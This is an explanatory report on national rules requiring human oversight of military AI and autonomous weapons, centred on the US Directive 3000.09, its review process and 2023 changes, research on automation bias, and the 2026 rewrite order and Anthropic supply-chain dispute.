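# Human oversight requirements for military AI: how national rules differ and whom they bind

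## What does it mean to require human oversight of a weapon?

Human oversight requirements for military AI are rules that keep people involved in the decision to use force when a weapon, or the software behind it, could make that decision alone. The United States adopted the first version of its rule in 2012. Other states have since written their own, and governments have discussed a shared rule at the United Nations since 2014. The rules differ in which weapons they cover, how much a person must decide, and what happens to anyone who ignores them.

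Weapons that find their own targets are much older than the current interest in AI. A sea mine needs no sailor to set it off. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional military education, the US Navy gave its Aegis air-defence system an autonomous mode decades ago because missiles arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. The more recent change is in the number of drones and the quality of their software. Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and software that recognises targets in their video is already routine there.

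Suppose a brigade wants to destroy the air-defence vehicles that keep its aircraft away. It launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. The crew orders it to search a 5 km by 5 km area for 30 minutes. Image-recognition software scans the drone's video for air-defence vehicles. A radio link sends the video to the crew and their orders to the drone, but hills and enemy jamming repeatedly interrupt it.

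Gubrud (2015) describes an earlier example of such a weapon, a small American cruise missile that would have loitered over a battlefield looking for tanks or missile launchers. The United States cancelled it in 2005, amid doubts about its reliability, controllability and legality.

### Categories of weapon

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This edition of the 2012 rule is current until the Pentagon completes a rewrite that the White House ordered in June 2026. The definitions depend on what the operator decides, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

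Once activated, an **autonomous weapon** can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An **operator-supervised weapon** is an autonomous weapon monitored by a person who can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A **semi-autonomous weapon** attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may track the target, choose when to fire, and steer the last stretch by itself. Many ordinary homing missiles are semi-autonomous.

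Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". Under the US definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, because it is a class of objects that could turn up anywhere. "Air-defence vehicles" is also a class, so the brigade's drone is an autonomous weapon. People chose the box, the half hour and the type of vehicle, but the software selects which vehicle to attack. *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), likewise keeps a weapon in the category even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

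Small changes in procedure would put the same drone in a different category. If it must send a picture of each vehicle and wait for approval before diving, it is semi-autonomous. If it dives on its own while the crew watches and can call off the attack, it is operator-supervised. Its category is less clear when jamming cuts the radio. The US definition refers to the ability to intervene that the designers built in, so on a literal reading the drone keeps its classification even while nobody can supervise it.

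A delay between spotting a target and attacking it can also make a weapon harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The US definitions leave open whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they hunted individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. The article also gives a real case in which the category depends as much on orders as on engineering. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target.

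The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to protect victims of war, defines autonomous weapons more broadly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes them as weapons whose sensors trigger a strike when something matches a stored "target profile", such as a shape, a heat signature or a radar signal. The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. This definition covers weapons that use no AI, including landmines, whereas the US directive excludes mines.

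A **decision-support system** is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve but does not fire weapons. The ICRC treats these systems separately from autonomous weapons, and the US definitions cover only weapon systems. CSIS objects that this boundary is in the wrong place, because software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones may soon do the target selection that the definition is about. The objection is fair even when people are still involved. For example, a program could find twelve probable air-defence vehicles in satellite images, and an officer could approve the list in under a minute for attack with ordinary missiles. The officer may have contributed very little, even though no autonomous weapon was used.

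### Why "in the loop" is too coarse

Officials and journalists often describe human oversight in terms of a "loop." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's terms: a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised autonomous weapon, and "out of the loop" of an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises.

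Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process is meant. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), a critique by a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The brigade's drone fits all three descriptions, so a minister could truthfully choose whichever one suited the audience. Its commander is in the loop for the decision to attack air defences in that box, the crew is on the loop while the radio works, and everybody is out of the loop for a dive made during jamming.

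DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of oversight. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* explains that the American Patriot air-defence system can select targets by itself but will not fire until a person presses "Confirm". That person counts as in the loop whether they think for ten minutes or press the button out of habit after one second. Being on the loop can mean even less. The Cove warns that in a fast engagement the supervisor will often be too slow to catch a mistake.

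The Pentagon has never had a policy that a human must always be in the loop, though officials often say it does. Providence's *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024) reports that defence officials have made this promise at countless conferences. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which varies with the weapon and its use. Many other states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which most readers take to be stricter. Neither standard requires a person to trigger every shot. The Congressional Research Service stresses this about the American standard, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania says that meaningful human control was always about the processes and rules that people set up around a weapon.

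### Where a person can decide

If oversight is a matter of process, it matters when people get to exercise judgment. The US directive and the UN experts' draft together cover seven points at which they can.

| Point | What people decide | The brigade's drone |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the weapon does alone, and what it shows its operator | Engineers choose whether it dives, waits or flies off when the radio fails |
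| Testing | Whether it works in realistic conditions, against an enemy who hides and deceives | Testers try it on decoys, camouflaged launchers and civilian lorries |
| Approval for service | Whether the tests and the legal review justify giving it to troops | Officials permit it in open country and forbid it over towns |
| Decision to launch | Whether to attack here and now with this weapon | The commander looks at the latest reconnaissance of the box |
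| Limits | Area, duration, type of target, number of strikes | 25 square kilometres, 30 minutes, air-defence vehicles, one dive |
| Supervision | Whether events still fit the plan | The crew watches the video while it lasts |
| Abort | Whether to stop | The crew orders the drone away, if the order gets through |

An unreliable radio link puts the last two rows in doubt, and is also a main reason militaries want autonomy. CSIS calls the link a "tether" and the critical weakness of today's drones, because most of them become useless once an enemy cuts it. A drone without the tether keeps working under jamming, but the army can't change its mind after launch, so human oversight depends more on the earlier decisions.

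How well a commander's decisions before launch can protect civilians depends on the place. Suppose a drone searches a box 5 km across for half an hour and dives on anything its software identifies as an air-defence vehicle. A lorry at 40 km/h crosses the box in seven and a half minutes, so the traffic the commander saw before launch may be gone long before the search ends, and other traffic will have replaced it. Suppose also that testers found that the software mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for an air-defence vehicle. At that rate, the expected number of false matches is 0.05 over a desert track with five lorries and five over a motorway with 500, and a single false match is enough to make the drone dive. The lorry drivers' safety therefore depends on the commander's choice of box, and the commander can choose well only if someone has passed on the error rate.

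This is why the UN draft combines limits on area, duration and target type with testing and training, and adds that a weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly, for instance by learning in flight. Some of the choices are made before a commander is involved. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a March 2026 briefing by a Stockholm research institute on procurement as the stage when a ministry specifies how people and machine will interact and carries out the legal review.

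### The law that oversight is meant to protect

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, regardless of who started it. Three of its rules matter most here.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objects, and never at civilians who take no part in the fighting or at civilian property.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not proceed if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
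- **Precautions:** attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

Image recognition helps with part of the first rule, because the software can estimate whether a shape is an air-defence vehicle. Proportionality requires weighing the value of destroying that vehicle at that moment against the harm to anyone in the house beside it, and the software has no information on either. The third rule assumes that somebody can still call off the attack.

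The ICRC concludes that all three rules presuppose human judgment about the particular situation. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, so the user must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful. For the brigade, that includes a strike on any matching vehicle, anywhere in 25 square kilometres, at any moment in half an hour. States disagree on whether the law requires a human decision.

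Air-defence vehicles are one of the easier cases because, like tanks and warships, they are military objectives by their nature. A second ICRC paper, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A drone instructed to hit such buses could easily strike one after it had regained its protection. An air-defence vehicle does not become civilian between launch and impact, though civilians may move into the area around it.

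In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, a hurried person with a poor video feed could make the result worse. The reason to require oversight is to make unlawful strikes rarer, and a rule that only adds a person may not do that.

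### Kinds of rule, and four meanings of "bind"

A requirement of human oversight can take several legal forms. An **internal military directive** is an instruction from a defence ministry to its own organisation. The US directive applies only to the component bodies of the Department of Defense. A **statute** comes from a legislature, and officials cannot repeal it. For example, Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to report any change to the directive within 30 days, but leaves the directive's content to the Pentagon.

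The weakest commitment between states is a **political declaration**, a public promise without legal force. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed an American one on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. A **treaty** obliges the states that join it. The obvious place for a treaty rule on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, but none deals specifically with autonomous ones. In November 2026 its 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. **Customary law** is unwritten. It forms when states generally follow a practice and accept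 it as a legal duty. It binds even states that signed nothing, with a narrow exception for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming.

Whether any of these rules "binds" someone depends on what the speaker means. An actor may be:

- **legally obliged**, because a valid rule of law covers its conduct, whether or not anyone enforces it;
- **punishable**, because some commander, court or other authority has the power to impose a penalty and a realistic chance of using it;
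- **politically committed**, because it has made a public promise and would lose standing by breaking it;
- **in fact restrained**, because it behaves as the rule asks, for whatever reason.

One of these can hold without the others. Suppose the brigade's commander knows of a crowded market inside the box and launches anyway, without taking any steps to protect the people there. The law of war forbids this, but punishment depends mostly on whether the commander's own state chooses to prosecute. If the government has endorsed the political declaration, its allies may protest. None of this physically stops the drone, though a software lock over populated areas or a crew that refuses the order might.

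The ICRC reports that armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent and supervise almost all of them in real time, although no treaty on autonomous weapons requires this. Their caution comes partly from the general law of war and probably partly from distrust of the weapons. The caution that comes from distrust may not last as the software improves.

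## What does the US directive require?

The US directive, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for how the Pentagon designs, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it bans no weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when the current edition came out in January 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to the trade news site Breaking Defense.

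People may still believe a ban exists because nobody has publicly identified an offensive autonomous weapon in American service. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports of one, but also no official statement that there are none. If the Pentagon has chosen not to field such weapons, no ban required that choice.

### Which weapons and users it covers

The Department of Defense directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat, whether or not the force they apply is lethal. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, points out that the directive binds only the department, so it does not cover police forces, border guards or the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

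The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand (with a laser or a wire, for instance), mines, unexploded ordnance, and any system that is not a weapon. Some of these exclusions are uncontroversial, since an ordinary artillery shell cannot select a target. The last one matters more because it leaves out decision-support systems, such as the software used to find a target for a homing missile, even though the directive covers the missile itself.

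### What every covered weapon must do

The central clause requires engineers to design each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A separate clause on conduct requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its troops may fire.

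Other clauses make the standard somewhat more specific. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and check that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI on new data. Later changes to the weapon require more testing. For example, the Congressional Research Service says that a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes its behaviour.

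The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, jamming and decoys as well as faulty code, but it does not require perfection. "Minimizing" failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. In 2023 the Pentagon added an explicit statement that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

A weapon must also finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. For the brigade's loitering munition, those limits are 30 minutes and 25 square kilometres. When jamming has cut the radio, the drone can't get that input, so it must break off at the limit by itself.

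The directive requires that trained operators have clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and that the Pentagon be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither requirement expressly includes a radio link that survives jamming, so a drone that detects a fault and aborts on its own would arguably comply, even though no person could recall it.

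Interfaces must show the weapon's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, a requirement that is hard to meet with modern image-recognition software if officials apply it strictly.

Weapons that use AI must follow five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. People must remain responsible for what the AI does; developers must take steps to minimise unintended bias; staff must understand how the system works and be able to trace how it was built; the system must have defined uses and be tested for them; and people must be able to shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways. These principles mostly overlap with the clauses above.

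### The senior review

Besides meeting these general duties, an autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval from three top officials, unless it fits an exemption. The first comes before formal development, the stage that follows early research. The second comes before fielding, or putting the weapon into operational use. Experiments and exercises do not count as fielding. Horowitz said the directive also does not cover the science and technology phase, so a prototype can fly before any of the three officials has considered it.

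Three officials review a system before development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They must verify the following.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
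|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or breaks off or seeks operator input | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for the risk to them | No separate check |
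| Failure and interference | The design minimises the chance and the consequences | Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in use, data or surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour |
| Training and interface | No separate check | Users have adequate training on the weapon's limits, and the interface is clear to them |
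| AI principles | Plans exist to comply with them | Deployment and use will comply |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

Four kinds of weapon skip this process and go through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, as long as they select equipment and not people;
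- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

An approved weapon needs new approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits.

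The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. The waiver covers only the review. The standard of human judgment and the testing requirements are in other parts of the directive and still apply.

It is unclear whether any weapon has been through the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo it. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that the department could not comment on individual weapons. The 2019 answer could mean that no programme had combined enough autonomy and force to require a review, or that those that did had received waivers.

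### The brigade's drone in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs the review. Its questions cover the exemptions and any earlier approval. If the answer to any of them is "yes", the weapon follows the ordinary process instead of the review.

The first version of the drone sends its crew a picture of each vehicle and dives only on one they approve. Because an operator selects every target, the drone is semi-autonomous and no under secretary has to review it. It still gets a legal review as part of ordinary procurement, and the rules on testing, training and interfaces still apply.

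The exemption becomes doubtful if the manufacturer adds a setting that lets the drone choose targets itself once the radio fails. The policy clause exempts only weapons without any mode in which they are intended to work autonomously, while the flowchart exempts weapons "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous ones. If a brigade promised to leave the setting off, the drone might meet the flowchart's test but not the policy clause's. Anduril's Altius drone raises the same question in practice. Whatever the answer at procurement, commanders need specific approval if they later want to use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

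In the other version, the crew sets the box, the half hour and the class "air-defence vehicles", and the drone picks the vehicle. Two possible exemptions don't apply, because the drone has no earlier approval and it explodes. It isn't exempt even if the crew watches the video and can call off the dive, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only defensive ones and this drone searches for its targets. It therefore needs all three signatures before development and three more before fielding. If it gets them, the brigade may use it without anyone approving each dive. Israel's Harpy, a drone that has hunted radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, would probably need the same approvals if the Pentagon bought it today.

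The word "defending" could make this result less clear. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A robot carrying supplies could wander near enemy tanks and fire on them, even if its type of weapon never received senior approval. The exemption forbids targeting people, but Kallenborn noted that tanks usually have people inside.

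### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 edition a set of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", prompted by a rule that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The basic standard and the double review both date from 2012. The 2023 edition made the review more thorough by adding limits on area to the existing limits on time, a check on risks to non-targets, and the AI principles. A new working group advises the reviewers. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a critic of these weapons, saw the clearer procedure as permission for project managers to proceed, since they could now see exactly what they had to do.

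Other changes loosened the rule. They added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and allowed exempt defensive weapons to work over a network, far from the people and places they protect. Breaking Defense observed that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and the remote supervisor could no longer see anything.

The Department of Defense's 2012 edition also explicitly barred armed drones in the semi-autonomous category from selecting new targets by themselves if communications failed. The new edition drops that rule. The change may matter less than it seems, because a drone designed to start choosing targets when jammed now has an autonomous mode and so needs the review. But the 2012 edition required designers to prevent this behaviour, whereas under the new one, whether a drone needs the review depends on what its designers intend.

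The 2023 waiver clause also dropped the exception for the legal check, the only part of the senior review that the deputy secretary could not waive in 2012. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy, so on a plain reading, a waiver removes senior officials' duty to confirm that the review is complete but not the duty to conduct it.

Human Rights Watch also objected to the wording. The 2012 measures were meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 ones provide "sufficient confidence". The new text also drops several references to "control", including one about unauthorised people taking over a weapon. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. That explanation is reasonable for a text about human judgment, but less so for a clause about unauthorised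 takeover.

### Should "appropriate" have a definition?

The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every case, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. An officer on a ship facing thirty missiles has no time to approve each shot, but the targets are plainly missiles. Someone operating a drone over a town has more time, but also far more ways to make a mistake. A single rule would be either too strict to defend the ship or too loose for the drone.

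Even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept part of this. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, but grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

Human Rights Watch objects that the text leaves unclear what level of human judgment is appropriate and who decides, though it does not dispute that human judgment is valuable. The objection about who decides goes a little too far, because three named officials must verify that weapons in the senior review meet the standard, and the armed services are responsible for the rest. The objection about the appropriate level is harder to answer. Courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care",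 but they publish rulings that show people what the words mean. The Pentagon has not published any decision about what counted as appropriate for a particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether the standard has ever stopped anything.

Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The directive bans neither. An autonomous weapon that targets soldiers does not qualify for the exemptions for defensive systems, but it can pass the senior review or receive a waiver.

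The directive also permits sales abroad, subject to the Pentagon's existing procedures for technology security and disclosure to foreign governments. It does not require buyers to apply the same standard of judgment, though officials could write that condition into a particular sale. Without such a condition, a buyer could fly a drone over a city with crews who had a week's instruction, even if reviewers had approved it only for open country and trained crews. Human Rights Watch correctly warns that the United States loses exclusive control of weapons it exports, though this applies to all arms exports.

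### Does a person's presence secure judgment?

People who have the chance to exercise judgment may not do so, though both sides of this dispute assume they will. The best-known evidence comes from the Patriot air-defence system, which has a fully automated mode as well as the one in which a person must confirm each shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), people held the final authority to fire in both cases and trusted wrong signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community.

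The 2012 and 2023 editions of the directive both exempt systems like the Patriot from the senior review when they defend against fast or massed attacks. The exemption makes sense given how little time a crew has to react to a missile. But it also means that the reviewers need not examine the interface and training for the kind of weapon in which human supervision has most notoriously failed. After the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to the defense secretary that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into a friendly-fire incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces (Gallego, 2026).

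Psychologists call over-trust in a machine's advice **automation bias**. The opposite error, **algorithm aversion**, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode correct output from the ship's Aegis system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

Experiments have found both errors. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which 135 people briefly saw a series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, though participants did not know this. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent,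 little better than guessing.

The participants were not soldiers, and the researchers did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Participants were unsure of their own memories and got no feedback on their performance, so it was reasonable to defer to a partner who might remember better. The experiment shows how far advice can sway people who cannot check it, and a drone crew with a poor video feed is in a similar position.

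People with military training did better in a task where they could check the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. The cadets took the test in May 2025, and the comparison group came from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022. Each participant had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which careful inspection gave the right answer.

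The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds, against 9.0 percent for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made no significant difference. These results roughly match how the directive's training and testing clauses are meant to work.

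The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but that figure is probably inflated. The cadets received AI advice in about 44 percent of their 1,180 easy rounds, or roughly 519 rounds. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because the paper counts advice as followed only when someone switches answers, a cadet who was right from the start would count as having rejected the advice.

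Cadets are not experienced officers either, and the experiment could not detect a failure to act when the software gives no warning. The three-year gap between the surveys is another weakness, because the public became much more familiar with AI in that time. The earlier nine-country study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), found that over-trust was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew more. If so, a short course on AI might increase over-trust.

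The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no automation bias. Researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. More detailed information closed the gap. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this as explanation making people evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. That would support the directive's demand for explainable technology, but closing the gap also means that people approved relatively more strikes based on the software's information,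 which is an improvement only if the software is right.

Differences between participants may explain much of the disagreement among these results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies, mostly outside the military, that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the other nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had little reason to be careful. So trained operators who take their work seriously are probably less prone to automation bias than the Patriot cases suggest.

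However, reliable machines make it harder for people to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The rigorous testing that the directive rightly requires could therefore make the remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

Operators in a war also face pressures absent from laboratory studies. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes how a commander who trusts instinct and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who follows the software can claim to have used the best tool available. Evidence from the field is disputed. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that *Black Box Warfare* itself recounts reports of Israeli operators in Gaza approving suggestions from Lavender, a system that flags suspected fighters,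 in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence level Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

The number of targets could wear down even a sceptical officer. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty in a day. One officer checking fifty targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

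Targeting errors would still occur without AI. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire on a location that radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated. The location was wrong, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, with a person still making the decision.

Such software would also influence which options the person considered. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander can see the alternatives but gives them too little weight. Here the software has removed alternatives before the commander looks. If it leaves the safest target off the list, an officer could study every entry carefully and still never consider that target. The experiments above did not test for this, because they all measured how people respond to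 advice they are shown.

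## Can the US government change or waive its own rule?

The executive branch can rewrite, waive or cancel the directive without anyone else's consent. President Donald Trump ordered a rewrite on June 5, 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ran out on September 3. As of early December, no revised text is public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a new version without publishing it. Congress should know which because of the 30-day reporting rule, but its defence committees do not have to publish what they receive.

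### An order to subordinates

If an Army programme manager began formal development of the brigade's drone without the senior review, they would be disobeying the department's leadership. Superiors could halt the programme or discipline the manager.

Senior leaders are much freer to change the rule. Ash Carter issued the 2012 edition as deputy secretary, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed the current one (DefenseScoop, 2023). Any successor can replace it, as can the secretary and the president, who both outrank the deputy. They don't have to consult the public first, because American law exempts military functions from the usual notice-and-comment procedure for new regulations.

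The directive also doesn't give outsiders a right to sue. Even if the drone killed a lorry driver and the driver's family could prove that the Pentagon had skipped the senior review, American courts would generally treat the directive as an internal matter between the department and its staff. They are even more reluctant to examine attacks abroad. In 2010, a federal appeals court threw out a case brought by the owners of El-Shifa, a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American cruise missiles had destroyed in 1998. The judges held that the decision to strike was a political question outside their power to review.

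The directive bans no weapon, so cancelling it would have a limited effect. The senior review and the autonomy-specific rules on testing and interfaces would end, but the law of war, the rules of engagement and ordinary procurement checks would still apply.

A change to the definitions could have a large effect and attract much less attention. If a new edition counted all the air-defence vehicles in a 5 km box as a "specific target group", the brigade's drone would count as semi-autonomous and would need neither the senior review nor a waiver.

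### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on adopting AI faster. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes its aim of "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components." The memorandum also called for AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A company that agrees can't forbid a particular use, such as selecting targets, unless it is illegal.

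If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human judgment, a use the policy rules out today would become lawful, provided it complied with the law of war. A vendor that had agreed to "any lawful use" would then have no contractual ground to object.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted firmer limits and sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

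Anthropic challenged two parallel designations made under different laws, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 the company sought a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

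The government's argument has some force, because an army would be unwise to depend on software that its maker could alter in the middle of a war. But that risk exists with any vendor that updates its own models, whatever its view of autonomous weapons. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither sets a standard of human judgment for weapons. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not set one, since the Pentagon could buy from a competitor with fewer objections.

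### The order to rewrite

Trump's June 5 order is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise". DefenseScoop describes it as a mandate for the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, which also reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. Besides setting the 90-day deadline, the memorandum requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS notes that the stated purpose is to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

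Until now, the Pentagon had to review the directive only once every ten years, which is far too slow for software that improves monthly. A yearly review could let officials tighten the rule soon after an accident, but it also gives those who find the rule inconvenient more chances to loosen it.

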